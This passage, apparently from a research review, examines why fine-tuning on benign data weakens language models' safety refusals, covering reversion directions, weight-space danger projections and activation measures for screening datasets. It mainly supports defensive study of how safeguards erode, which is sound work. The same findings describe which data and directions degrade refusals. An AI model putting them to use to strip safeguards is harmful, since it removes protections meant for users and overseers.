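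The account also gives some support to the shortcut in *DataShield*, which replaces the model's own answer with the activation just before it. Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that this activation reflects how inclined the model is to refuse. The shortcut could therefore identify requests that the model would have declined, even if it reveals little about how ordinary answers differ.

Gradient scores should respond to the same examples. A gradient that strongly lowers the probability of refusal openings will conflict with the gradients of refusals, and two-sided anchoring gives higher scores to examples with that conflict.

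But refused requests can't explain most of the damage from ordinary datasets. As a comparison, Wang, Hu and colleagues used 100 Alpaca requests from He and colleagues' work. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused only 2% of them, yet training on those examples produced a harmfulness score of 1.59 on one test, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data. GSM8K's effect on OLMo-2-13B is even harder to explain this way, since a model has little reason to refuse school arithmetic.

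### A pull towards earlier training

Models are trained mostly on ordinary text and comparatively little on safety. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes an explanation that depends less on the individual example: safety training moves a model only a short distance from the behaviour it learned earlier, and later fine-tuning tends to pull it back.

The researchers defined a reversion direction from the model's training history and measured how closely the change in the model's activations followed it. The cosine similarity between the change and the direction was 0.43 after the first training step and 0.65 by step 20. Every measurement was above the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is easy to exceed because activations tend to vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, so many meaningful directions might exceed it too.

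Their intervention is stronger evidence. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction during fine-tuning, harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. Movement along this direction therefore contributes to the damage in their set-up. They don't claim it is the only direction that matters for safety.

A pull common to most fine-tuning would help explain why even low-scored examples can weaken refusals. But the data must at least affect how strong the pull is, because GSM8K and MedQA leave most models' refusals intact after the same number of steps as Alpaca.

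Someone with an earlier checkpoint could also score training data by projecting each answer onto the reversion direction, which runs from the safety-trained model back to that checkpoint, and subtracting the projection of the model's own answer. This score would need no harmful examples, but it would still need the usual test of training on high- and low-scored data.

### Weights or activations

A direction in the weights has an obvious advantage for prediction, because training changes weights directly. Wang and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, and at each step $t$ they projected the total weight change onto the danger direction from their SQSD score:

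$$p_{\text{danger}}(t) = \langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \hat V_{\text{danger}} \rangle$$

The projection rose steadily for danger directions built from two unsafe datasets. It first climbed from 0 to 6.0 while a reward model's safety rating fell only from 5 to 4, then rose more slowly while the rating dropped below 1. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, which fits the earlier finding that removing this direction from SQSD barely narrowed the gap between the riskiest and safest groups.

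This sequence is consistent with the idea that a model can drift somewhat before its refusals collapse, which is why Wang and colleagues compute SQSD at a sensitive checkpoint.

The trajectory lacks a comparison with data that leave refusals intact. Wang and colleagues built the danger direction with supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training as the Dolly run, but built the safety direction from preferences between answers. Some of the drift towards danger could therefore come from features common to all supervised fine-tuning, such as the format of the answers.

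Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the total changes in Llama-3.1-8B's attention value matrices after 25 training steps across several runs. The table gives the cosine between the changes from each benign run and those from runs on two openly harmful datasets, ShadowAlign and LLM-LAT.

| Benign training data | ShadowAlign | LLM-LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers to requests the model tended to refuse | 0.30 | 0.14 |
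| The same answers to ordinary requests | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The ordinary requests barely weakened refusals in a similar run, yet they moved the weights nearly as far in the harmful directions. The two harmful runs had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with each other, lower than ShadowAlign's similarity with ordinary benign data. So there may be no single harmful direction, and similarity to one harmful run can largely reflect what any two fine-tuning runs have in common.

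The difference is clearer in the 5% of weights where the two benign runs diverged most. In those weights, the cosine with LLM-LAT was 0.13 for the damaging data and 0.04 for the ordinary data. Wang, Hu and colleagues chose the weights after seeing the runs, so this is only weak evidence for looking at safety-critical parameters instead of the whole model. Subtracting the direction of an ordinary benign run might remove more of the shared movement than subtracting a safety direction.

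For activations, the evidence favours a direction from refusal to compliance, measured just before the answer. In all eight models that Cao and colleagues studied, this direction separates the versions with weakened refusals from the others. No one has run a comparable test of a danger direction in the weights, and the evidence for an evil or sycophancy direction is weaker still. However, the finding concerns how a model processes harmful requests after training. It doesn't show that the training recipes furthest along the compliance direction are the ones that cause the shift, because training on one kind of input can move the activations for another kind in a different direction.

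The same measurement could help choose between datasets, though it requires a short pilot run. In seven of the eight models, after only 200 training examples, every run that ended with weakened refusals had already lost more separation than any run that kept them. Measuring the separation takes one forward pass per harmful request, without generated answers or a judge. The results are comparable only between versions of the same model. Versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50 of the separation, yet their compliance rose by at most 8 points, while versions of Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 and their compliance rose by 11 to 20 points.
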